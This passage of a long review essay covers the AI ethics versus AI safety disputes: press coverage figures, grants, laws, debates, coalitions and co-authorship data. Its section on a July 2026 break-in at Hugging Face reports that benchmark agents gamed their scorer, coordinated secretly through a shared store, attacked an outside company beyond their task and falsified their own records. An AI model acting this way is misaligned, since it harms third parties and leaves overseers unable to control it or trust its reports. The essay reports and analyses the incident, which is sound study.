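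The number of articles that mentioned AGI rose from 15 to 100, but their share of all articles stayed at about 1.9 percent. Stories of every kind multiplied, which resembles the spillover model, but ChatGPT is a more likely cause of the growth than fear of extinction. The data end on 31 May 2023, so they include the reaction to the pause letter but only a day of the reaction to the extinction statement.

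Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, covered a longer period, from January 2022 to October 2024. They began with 1.2 million online articles, kept those from national news outlets whose text they could download, and used a language model to pick out 16,312 articles from 27 countries that described something bad about AI. An article could fall into more than one category:

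| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Society, including lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Law and rights, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Effects on the mind, including over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Harmful content, including child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environment | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13 percent of the articles, nearly twice as many as mentioned extinction. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 versus 6.8 percent). Ethics researchers have more reason to complain about coverage of the environment, one of the main concerns in "Stochastic Parrots". It appeared in about a quarter as many articles as extinction did.

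The percentages are approximate because the sample contains only English-language articles and excludes most paywalled ones, and the language model's labels matched human ones only moderately well. The bigger limitation is that Allaham and colleagues give totals for the whole period, which can't show whether stories about extinction displaced others in the spring of 2023. But the totals do show that extinction didn't dominate the news. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also finds that journalists emphasize tangible harms more than the research literature does.

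### Grants and jobs

At the end of 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side, looked for signs that the ethics camp had lost attention or money since the pause letter. Häggström, summarising Grunewald's review, thinks it points quite clearly to a substantial gain for AI ethics that year, but he warns against strong conclusions about the cause.

Grunewald found that Google searches for leading ethics researchers and organisations had mostly held steady or risen. In his statistical model, which controlled for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. The same rise went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a fall of 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics". Most of the other effects were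 indistinguishable from zero. The model assumes that only general interest in AI influenced both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is unrealistic.

Ethics researchers gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, with sudden jumps for Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender. But all three were publicly attacking the pause letter or the extinction statement at the time, so their new followers may have come for the dispute rather than out of concern about present harms such as low pay for data workers.

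The grants are better evidence because they paid for work. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, an increase from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

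Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so Ford may have been planning the August grants before most people had heard of the pause letter. Nobody knows what Ford would have given without the letter. Still, talk of extinction seems unlikely to have diverted this money, because Ford was not choosing between DAIR and alignment research, and the donors who paid for alignment were unlikely to have funded Gebru instead.

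Competition for money is more plausible within companies, because one executive may control the budgets for both safety research and work on present harms. Lazar and Nelson observed that AI firms were investing in safety research while cutting trust and safety teams. This fits the distraction argument, although technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff at the time. Competition for talent is harder to trace, because a graduate who takes up alignment might otherwise have studied bias or worked in an unrelated field.

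### Laws

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into steps. According to the argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the debate, helps companies steer it towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist, all of which distracts from present harms. For each step, they ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. For example, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the growth and much of the fear.

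Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer, but readers can check the laws that the paper cites. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the first big American measure after the extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had argued that month that putting hypothetical existential harms first shifted resources and legislative attention away from existing ones. She called the order "quite comprehensive". (Donald Trump revoked all of it in January 2025.)

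In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said the vetoed bill could hinder innovation and overlooked smaller, specialised systems that might be just as disruptive. This is nearly the reverse of the distraction argument, because a politician used a point familiar from AI ethics to reject a law that many safety advocates wanted.

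Both camps got something out of the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, two years before the pause letter, as a law about particular uses of AI such as hiring, credit and policing. Legislators kept those rules and in 2023 added duties for the makers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that could pose "systemic" risks. The Act's preamble lists loss of control among the risks to consider, along with bias and discrimination. Legislators also required some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on people's rights, and the makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data.

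Friedrich suggests that the pause letter may even have helped by speeding up the Act, because the letter prompted some members of the European Parliament who doubted its claims about extinction to write their own open letter. The timing is consistent with this, but the release of ChatGPT had already forced the Parliament to reconsider its draft.

These laws show that legislators did not ignore present harms, but not what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Some researchers do find that talk of extinction crowds out present harms at international meetings. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández and colleagues compare the harms that researchers have documented with the concerns of influential international initiatives. They find a "visibility gap", because the initiatives concentrate on abstract and mostly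 hypothetical dangers. They attribute the gap to private interests, geopolitics and unequal power, so on their account talk of extinction may be as much a result of those forces as a cause of the gap.

The Bletchley summit is the best example of the zero-sum model, because a two-day meeting has a fixed number of sessions. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with catastrophe-related subjects, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international summits naturally deal with global dangers, just as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than local air pollution. That is only partly convincing, because a biased model sold in a hundred countries is an international problem too.

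Elsewhere, politicians' enthusiasm for AI looks like a bigger obstacle than their fear of it. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examined AI policy in Africa and found that economic development dominated. The documents covered safety in comparatively little depth, and that coverage was overwhelmingly about near-term concerns. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a British House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it could not rule out a catastrophe.

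The two camps' policies can also conflict even when both get plenty of attention. A commenter on Friedrich's summary pointed out that many people worried about extinction had wanted only a few companies to build advanced AI, because fewer competitors would mean less of a race. That would concentrate power, one of the ethics camp's main complaints. The commenter added that a government that really feared extinction might sacrifice civil liberties to prevent it. Friedrich answered that competition law and taxes could deal with the concentration of power. They might, but more attention would not resolve this disagreement over what to do.

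Narayanan, one of the pause letter's first critics, has given up the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he wrote on X that he had been wrong, but that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier and had since said so in talks and podcasts. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy, and thought that events had not borne out the fears about either. He wrote that since Biden's order the two camps had often benefited from each other, though they were unwilling to work together.

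### "Speculative" and "real" harms

The distraction argument gets much of its force from the assumption that present harms are real and extinction is not. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Washington Post article that called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". It is hypothetical in the sense that AI has never caused an extinction, whereas police have already arrested people because of faulty face-recognition matches. But nobody could regulate AI after human extinction, so we can learn little from the lack of past cases. The useful evidence is about whether the earlier steps towards such a disaster can happen.

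Some of the ethics camp's concerns are also forecasts, such as that synthetic media will ruin democracy or that a few companies will hold power permanently. Other concerns are about present harms that could also add to existential risk, as Dori-Hacohen argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which the pause letter cited.

The record of present harms has grown. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) draws on the international safety report, the project Bengio took on after Bletchley, which describes people using AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images. It also cites work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found growing news coverage of cyberattacks, threats to children and disruption to jobs. The safety report began at a summit on extreme risks but now documents ordinary crime,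 which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such summits distract from present harms. The report adds that there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

How much attention extinction deserves depends on how likely it is. Time spent on a negligible risk is wasted even if nobody neglects anything else, but governments should put some effort into a substantial risk even if that leaves less for other work. Grunewald concluded that the two camps would do better to argue about the size of the risks than about which side was distracting from the other's concerns. Since then, AI agents have provided some evidence about the early steps toward extinction.

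### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory.

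On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a string of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. One agent discovered that it could leave messages there by creating folders, and other agents found the messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

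Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag without doing the task. Their written reasoning assumed that the automatic scorer would check their records and reject a flag obtained this way, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool it. OpenAI had apparently not set up any such check. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents ran experiments that put their own scores at risk to get information for the others.

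On 11 July about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. They also looked for ways to falsify their own records, and about 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 full records. That was so many that they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they say such agents are often unreliable. Their remit did not include a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. These limits affect the exact numbers more than the main finding, since OpenAI does not dispute that its agents carried out the attack.

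The break-in supports one part of the argument for existential risk, the prediction that a capable system would gather resources and conceal its conduct whatever its goal. Bostrom could only reason about such behaviour in 2014, but there are now records of it. These agents were only trying to get a passing grade, yet they coordinated in secret, attacked an outside company and tampered with the evidence. Cotra said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that they kept coordinating even after they had found the answers.

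Swoboda and colleagues quote Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't see a machine trying to kill them and switch it off. The attack also counts against the idea that people would notice in time, since the agents had been using their message board for more than two days before it began.

The argument that AI could cause human extinction needs much more support than this attack provides. Wijk and colleagues found no plan to harm people and no aims beyond the test. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the report does not describe agents fighting to keep running. To kill everyone, a machine would need aims that outlast a single task and enough power to defeat people trying to stop it. Nobody can calculate the chance of that from one break-in. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised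 me*, called it a major warning shot and thought it might be the last, though the first claim is easier to support.

An ethics researcher can describe the same events without mentioning rogue machines. A company gave its agents impossible tasks, let them share a system that was not designed to keep them apart, and damaged somebody else's business. This description is also accurate, and a court could hold OpenAI responsible without deciding what the agents wanted. Loss of control on this scale is now a present harm.

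Both descriptions depend on records that belong to OpenAI. The investigators saw them at the company's invitation, and OpenAI could remove anything non-public from their report. The DAIR statement had called for rules requiring companies to disclose how they build their systems. A similar rule about what those systems do would help investigators of the next break-in.

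## Accelerationists and attempts at an alliance, 2022–2024

Ethics researchers and safety advocates both wanted to restrain AI companies in some way, but from 2022 a third camp on Twitter, the accelerationists, argued that restraint was the real danger. Häggström counts Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun among them. He writes that they mainly fear excessive caution and regulation will delay or prevent the prosperity AI could bring, so they want companies to race ahead without burdensome safety standards. The two older camps now had a common opponent, but each could also ally with the accelerationists against the other.

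### e/acc and Andreessen's manifesto

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a play on "effective altruism", began in 2022 among Twitter users who mostly posted under false names. The best-known account, "Beff Jezos", belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and was starting a company to make AI hardware. Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023. Verdon and his friends argued that the laws of physics favour whatever captures and uses more energy, so civilisation should grow as fast as it can. Even if the physics were right, it would not follow that people should want such growth. Most supporters did not depend on this argument. They added "e/acc" to their profiles, as Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator did, and called their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

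Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on 16 October 2023. In its 5,200 words, he used "We believe" 113 times and called AI a "philosopher's stone" that could cure illnesses and stop pandemics (Fortune, 2023). He had published a similar essay in June, and a second Fortune article described both as largely attacks on his ideological opponents.

Those opponents included both older camps. According to 404 Media, Andreessen wrote that his enemies were bad ideas rather than bad people, and that a campaign against technology and life had gone on for sixty years under various names. The names he listed include "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that he would have made a powerful case for innovation if he had left the list out. That month, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto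 with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a podcast with his business partner, he answered questions from X users and discussed how technology could help marginalised communities.

Andreessen also wrote that impeding AI is "a form of murder", because AI would save lives. Suppose AI would eventually prevent a million deaths a year, so that a six-month delay leads to 500,000 deaths. If the delay also lowers the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by one in 10,000, it prevents 800,000 deaths on average. Anyone who counts lives as he does therefore has to estimate the risk, not just put it on a list of bad ideas. His argument is weaker still against much of AI ethics, since stopping the police from using an inaccurate face-recognition program does not delay medical research.

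A month after the manifesto, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He was back within five days. Two of the directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism, and many e/acc accounts blamed the movement for nearly destroying a successful company.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, LeCun, an accelerationist, and Melanie Mitchell, a Santa Fe Institute computer scientist often grouped with the ethics camp, argued on the same side of a debate in Toronto. They opposed the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", which Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark defended.

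Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's former colleague) mainly studies how machine intelligence differs from human intelligence. But Häggström calls her an AI ethicist, and *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* puts her in the same group as Gebru and Kate Crawford, who worry most about what powerful people will do with AI. She debated existential risk with Stuart Russell on a Munk podcast in February 2021, as his research centre, CHAI, noted in *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

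LeCun and Mitchell gave different reasons for their shared conclusion. In interviews recorded by The Hub (2023) before the debate, LeCun compared AI to the jet engine, saying that nobody could have made a turbojet safe in 1930 because nobody had invented one yet. He expected engineers to build human-level AI in small steps, testing each version in a sandbox that they could switch off, and to stop if they could not make it safe. He also thought machines would not want to dominate people, because that desire comes from our evolution as a social species, and he said that orangutans don't have it.

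Mitchell thought AI systems had no wishes. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep programs out. She looked into the story and found that a human had suggested hiring the worker and typed everything in, and that GPT-4 could not use the web. The only existential scenario she found plausible was deliberate misuse, and she expected society to be resilient enough to survive it. She also called it "great marketing" for a company to say its product could destroy humanity.

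The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against both LeCun and Mitchell. OpenAI's agents acted without a human typing in each step, and their only goal was to pass a test, which fits Bengio's account better than LeCun's. Bengio had told The Hub that control is useful for almost any goal, so a machine would not need an evolved wish for power to seek it. Mitchell was still right about GPT-4, which Bengio agreed was not dangerous by itself.

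Von Wendt (2023) compares the four speakers' positions from the safety side in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. LeCun thought superintelligence was possible but controllable, while Mitchell thought it was out of reach for the foreseeable future. LeCun feared that caution would stifle innovation, and Mitchell feared that it would distract from the harms AI was already causing. They would probably have disagreed about many laws, since Mitchell told The Hub she was optimistic about governments regulating AI.

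Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it. Afterwards, 64 percent supported it and 36 percent opposed it, according to the updated results quoted under von Wendt's post. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

We can't conclude much from such a small swing. The voting system had broken down, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and it is unclear how many people replied. With 500 replies, the margin of error would be about four points either way. The people who replied may also have differed from those who did not. Nearly two-thirds of the final votes still favoured the losing side.

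### The other two pairings

Häggström prefers an alliance of ethics and safety against accelerationism, because both camps take AI's risks seriously and want companies to be careful. The clearest example came in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to ban American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Andreessen's firm favoured the ban, while the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

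The ban threatened laws on deepfakes and biased hiring software as well as laws on catastrophic risks, so both camps could oppose it without changing their minds about extinction. Stix and Maas had recommended this kind of agreement in 2021, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. But the two camps were not solely responsible for the vote, since many state governments, including Republican ones, also wanted to keep their powers.

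Torres pairs safety with accelerationism instead, arguing that advocates of both want a posthuman future. Häggström sees some support for this in Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which he describes superintelligence as extremely dangerous but urges the United States to build it before China does. His position is consistent if a Chinese lead is the greater danger, but a race leaves less time for the safety research he considers essential. Aschenbrenner belongs to both camps, but he is not representative of the people who signed the pause letter, who wanted to stop the race.

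### Proposals for peace

The blogger Scott Alexander called for an alliance on 12 December 2022, less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Users had already found ways to make it write racist slurs or explain how to cook methamphetamine, despite its safeguards. Häggström quotes Alexander's conclusion that people who want less racist AI and people who fear "murderbots" should "get on the same side right away". Alexander argued that neither group could get what it wanted while the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs".

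That is true of harms the company is trying to prevent, but not of harms it causes on purpose, such as those from selling surveillance software that works as intended. Better control would make such a product more effective, so an ethics researcher could accept Alexander's description of the problem and still want outsiders to control the company.

Some of Alexander's readers did not share his interest in less racist AI. One commenter asked what was wrong with a chatbot that made racist remarks, since plenty of humans did. Another was pleased that "the woke" would never be able to make full use of very capable AI, because they would have to lobotomise it first. An ethics researcher who followed a link to the post and read the comments might well have doubted that she was welcome.

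Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, argued against a narrowly technical approach to AI safety in the journal Science in 2023. Lazar summarises their case in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*. They wanted researchers to study an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. A program that advises doctors, for example, may pass every laboratory test and still do harm because the hospital gives nobody time to check its advice.

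Lazar then helped bring the two camps together at Stanford on 16 and 17 November 2023. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports that safety researchers met people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. People on both sides read the article in *Science*. Data & Society, which had endorsed the DAIR statement's account of present harms, put the article first in the reading list *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*. Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute and Luke Thorburn, who had co-written a peace proposal, helped write *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025). Curtis and colleagues found "significant overlap" in what the different groups wanted from AI and suggested research that would build on it.

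Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders were less conciliatory. In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), they divided the debate into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors". The warriors are a broader group than the accelerationists. They talk about national security and competition with China, though Schneier and Sanders wrote that some are simply after money. The group includes Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, who said they favoured some regulation, as well as investors who wanted none.

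Schneier and Sanders agreed with the reformers, their name for the ethics camp, but said civilisation was big enough to deal with more than one problem at a time. They proposed more transparency, legal accountability and a publicly run AI project to compete with the companies. Safety advocates could have supported the first two proposals, but elsewhere in the essay Schneier and Sanders called the advocates' fears "hype" and wrote that a dogmatic longtermist would willingly sacrifice the well-being of people alive today. They also repeated the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that we will see existential dangers coming in time to change course, a claim the Hugging Face attack has made harder to believe.

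Bristow and colleagues gave the most practical advice, in 2024. They recommended five strategies:

- Organisations should give different teams responsibility for different kinds of risk, so that nobody has to settle which matters most.
- Researchers should work with people from other disciplines and backgrounds.
- They should test disputed claims with evidence wherever they can.
- Individuals should act as "surprising validators", which means saying so openly when they agree with the other side.
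- Companies and governments should sometimes let the public help decide how AI systems behave.

A surprising validator is useful because people tend to discount praise from an ally. If a safety researcher says that biased hiring software needs regulation, an ethics researcher learns more than they would from hearing a colleague say it. Other safety researchers learn something too. Bristow and colleagues describe groups in which many members privately disagree with the group's usual position but keep quiet because each thinks they are the only one. One person who speaks up can show the others that they aren't alone.

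Arvind Narayanan did this when he publicly gave up the distraction argument. Giving each risk its own team is less promising, since a company can then cut the team working on present harms, as several had done.

The five strategies are also better suited to resolving misunderstandings than grievances. In their full paper, Bristow and colleagues record complaints that some ethics researchers suffered professionally for raising concerns, often at the hands of companies that now invest heavily in alignment or at least claim to support it. Safety researchers complain that critics answer them with insults instead of arguments. Public agreement may help with the complaint about insults, but it does little to address the complaints about professional harm.

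### California's SB 1047

In 2024 both camps had to decide how to respond to SB 1047, a California bill that Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February. It applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut the models down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to comply led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

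Most of the safety camp supported the bill. The Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored it with the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. That last group had its own reason to join, because the bill also planned a public computing cluster for researchers who could not afford the companies' machines. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk posted on X that California should probably pass the bill, even though it would have covered his company's largest models.

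The accelerationists opposed the bill. Andreessen's firm lobbied against it and LeCun criticised it in public. They argued that it would deter companies from releasing models for anyone to download and modify, since a developer can't control what strangers do with a copy. Wiener met part of this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer still controlled. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. Altman had asked for federal rules a year earlier, when he told the Senate that the most powerful models should be licensed, so OpenAI had not completely reversed its position, but its opposition to the bill gave some support to Whittaker and Bender's suspicions.

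The ethics camp had no common position on SB 1047. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, which shared many of the camp's concerns, urged Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. Mozilla and Hugging Face, which had sided with ethics researchers on other questions, warned about its effect on freely available models. Gebru and Bender were not prominent in the campaign on either side. Bristow and colleagues had listed open models among the questions that cut across the two camps, and the debate over the bill supported this. Distrust of big companies can lead people to want strict duties for those companies or free access to their technology for small developers, and in this case the two aims conflicted.

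Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, explains why someone concerned with present harms might not care much about SB 1047. The bill defined safety as the prevention of mass casualties and huge financial losses. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had also covered discrimination, bias, and whether a system was safe in ordinary use, so a model could meet one standard and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea that different groups can share without agreeing on its meaning. Biden's executive order had used the word for everything from civil rights to biological weapons, which helped it appeal to both camps. SB 1047 had to specify which harms a company could be taken to court over, and most of them were harms the safety camp worried about.

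Wang's criticism is a weak reason to oppose this bill, though it is a good reason to want other laws as well. A bridge safety law does not have to address discrimination by toll collectors. The bill's whistleblower protections could also have helped the next employee in Gebru's position, but only if her warning concerned the kinds of danger the bill covered.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it did not cover smaller systems. A year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. It is narrower than SB 1047 and closer to the transparency demanded in the DAIR statement, although it also focuses on catastrophic risks.

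### Coalitions since 2025

FLI's statement against superintelligence, published in October 2025, brought together people who agree on little else. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The coalition united left and right much more visibly than it united AI safety and AI ethics. Gebru and Bender were not among its prominent supporters. They had an obvious reason to stay away, since a call to prohibit superintelligence assumes that somebody might build it. Bannon's support is also unlikely to have attracted researchers who work on racial bias.

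In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety assembled a stranger coalition behind a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported that month. The signatories include Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and range from safety researchers to accelerationists. Häggström once found that pairing absurd, but the signatories agree about a company's conduct rather than a posthuman future. Accelerationists may sign because they resent Anthropic's support for regulation, and safety researchers because they think the company has broken its promises. Whittaker and Gebru had accused AI companies of hypocrisy years earlier, yet the best-known signatories are not from the ethics camp.

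The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has tried to build a more permanent alliance between ethics researchers and safety advocates. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two fields work together on shared problems, and they cite the association as a sign that this has begun. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before the governments' summit there. Its first president, Stuart Russell, had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, so some ethics researchers may see the association as another invitation from safety advocates.

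## What the clashes had in common and what Twitter added

Eight clashes between June 2020 and May 2023 drew most of the attention. Their subjects ranged from a face-sharpening program to human extinction.

| Clash | Trigger | First mover | Main accusation | Form | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE, June 2020 | A program turned a blurred Obama into a white man | LeCun, who blamed the training data | He lectured a specialist on her own subject | Thread and replies | LeCun left Twitter for a time |
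| Gebru and Google, December 2020 | The "Stochastic Parrots" paper | Google, which asked her to withdraw it | The company silenced a critic | Tweets and a staff letter | Gebru, then Margaret Mitchell, lost her job |
| Longtermism, from 2021 | Writings by Oxford philosophers | Torres | The view makes present suffering look negligible | Magazine essays | A wider audience for critics and longtermists |
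| Bostrom's email, January 2023 | A search of an old mailing list | Bostrom, who published the email | Racism, then a poor apology | Web page and a thread | A seven-month inquiry at Oxford |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Rapid progress in language models | Future of Life Institute | Hype and neglect of present harms | Open letter, threads, DAIR statement | Publicity but no pause |
| Bengio and TESCREAL, May 2023 | Bengio cited Bostrom | Gebru | Ties to eugenics | Thread and label | The label spread before the paper came out |
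| Hinton, May 2023 | A question on CNN | Hinton, who ranked the dangers | He had not backed women who warned earlier | Television and press interviews | He called bias urgent but kept his ranking |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Experts' private worries about AI | Center for AI Safety | A distraction that serves companies | One sentence, then tweets and interviews | Governments took up the subject |

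Only the PULSE argument began on Twitter. The others started in an office, a magazine, a mailing-list archive, a blog or a television studio, or on an organisation's website, and people would have argued about most of them without Twitter. Twitter made the replies faster. Bender criticised the pause letter in detail within about a day of the leak, while the DAIR statement came two days later.

The quarrels also came in bursts, which is normal for Twitter. *The Ebb and Flow of Controversial Debates on Social Media* (2017) followed four controversial topics on the site for five years. Discussion became more polarized when an outside event drew more people in, but polarization did not rise lastingly.

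In most of the eight cases, people soon moved from discussing a claim to discussing the person who had made it. LeCun and Gebru began by arguing about training data and ended by arguing about manners. When Hinton compared two dangers, his critics asked why he had not defended Gebru at Google. When Bengio wrote about how a rogue AI might arise, Gebru responded by citing an email that Bostrom had sent in 1996. Some of these questions were fair, since people who warn the public about an industry should expect questions about their own years in it, but no answer could settle whether the original claim was true.

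AI safety advocates played no part in the first two clashes. In the other six, ethics researchers or Torres made the main accusation, usually after someone on the safety side had published something about their own concerns. This doesn't necessarily mean that the ethics camp was more aggressive. These cases became famous because somebody answered, and the table leaves out insults that their targets ignored.

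### Who asked whom to be quiet?

Häggström concluded that calls for the other side to leave the limelight come "overwhelmingly" from AI ethics, though he had expected to find both camps accusing each other equally of stealing attention. He says the safety researchers he talks to almost never complain about ethics researchers' work, but are annoyed to hear that their own warnings are harmful and ought to stop. Häggström leans towards safety himself, and he offers impressions from reading and conversation rather than a count.

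Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have since partly checked Häggström's impression. They looked for research papers that discuss the other field mainly to reject its perspective, and found 26 from ethics conferences and six from a collection of safety papers. Among papers that mention the other field at all, 5.5 percent of the ethics papers confront it, compared with 0.9 percent of the safety papers. This fits Häggström's impression, but rejecting an argument is different from asking for silence. One of the ethics papers, for example, makes the ordinary academic criticism that fears of losing control assume AI systems work better than they often do.

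Nature made the clearest request for silence in an editorial telling people to stop talking about AI doomsday. None of the safety organisations in these disputes published anything like it about bias research. The nearest equivalents are Yudkowsky's old prediction that talk of ethics would distract from technical work and a worry on the safety side, reported by Bristow and colleagues, that dealing only with present algorithmic harms may be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

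The difference partly follows from what each side believes. If warnings about extinction are marketing that helps companies avoid regulation, every new warning does harm, and it makes sense to want fewer of them. But if extinction is a real danger, research on biased software is at worst less important, and stopping it would make nobody safer. A safety advocate can therefore look down on ethics research for years without asking anyone to give it up, and Häggström's comparison would miss that contempt.

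According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers complain that people on the safety side called their concerns "pet issues" or a fight about status, ignored their expertise, and gloated when the press began covering existential risk. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals, so outsiders cannot check every complaint. Anonymous accounts on Twitter were cruder.

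Häggström is right about public requests between the two camps, but his comparison leaves out employers. They had the most power to silence ethics researchers, did not need to ask on Twitter, and did more than anyone else in these cases to stop a researcher from speaking. Google asked Gebru to withdraw a paper and then ended her employment. AI safety advocates had nothing to do with that, and it would be unfair to blame them for it. But the head of Google's own AI laboratory signed the extinction statement two and a half years later, and a former colleague of Gebru's might well have seen the same company as an opponent both times.

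### In print, the fields mostly ignored each other

Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and ethics researchers write papers together, and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed inside one camp. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They labelled each author by the keywords in their papers, so someone whose papers matched only safety terms was a safety author, and someone whose papers matched both lists was mixed. They then removed everyone with a single paper and counted pairs of co-authors.

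The published percentages imply that, out of 1,000 such pairs, about 469 would consist of two safety authors, 362 of two ethics authors, and 169 of one from each camp. That puts about 831 pairs inside one camp, compared with about 500 if the same people had paired up at random, so the camps are more separate than chance would explain.

These three groups leave out mixed authors, who made up 51 percent of the people in the network. The overall figure of 83.1 percent matches the separate figures for safety (73.5 percent) and ethics (68.2 percent) exactly if every pair counted was safety with safety, ethics with ethics, or one of each. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left mixed authors out of the calculation or assigned each one to a side. Either method makes the fields look further apart than they are. But the keyword labels are crude, and an alignment researcher who once wrote about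 fairness would count as mixed.

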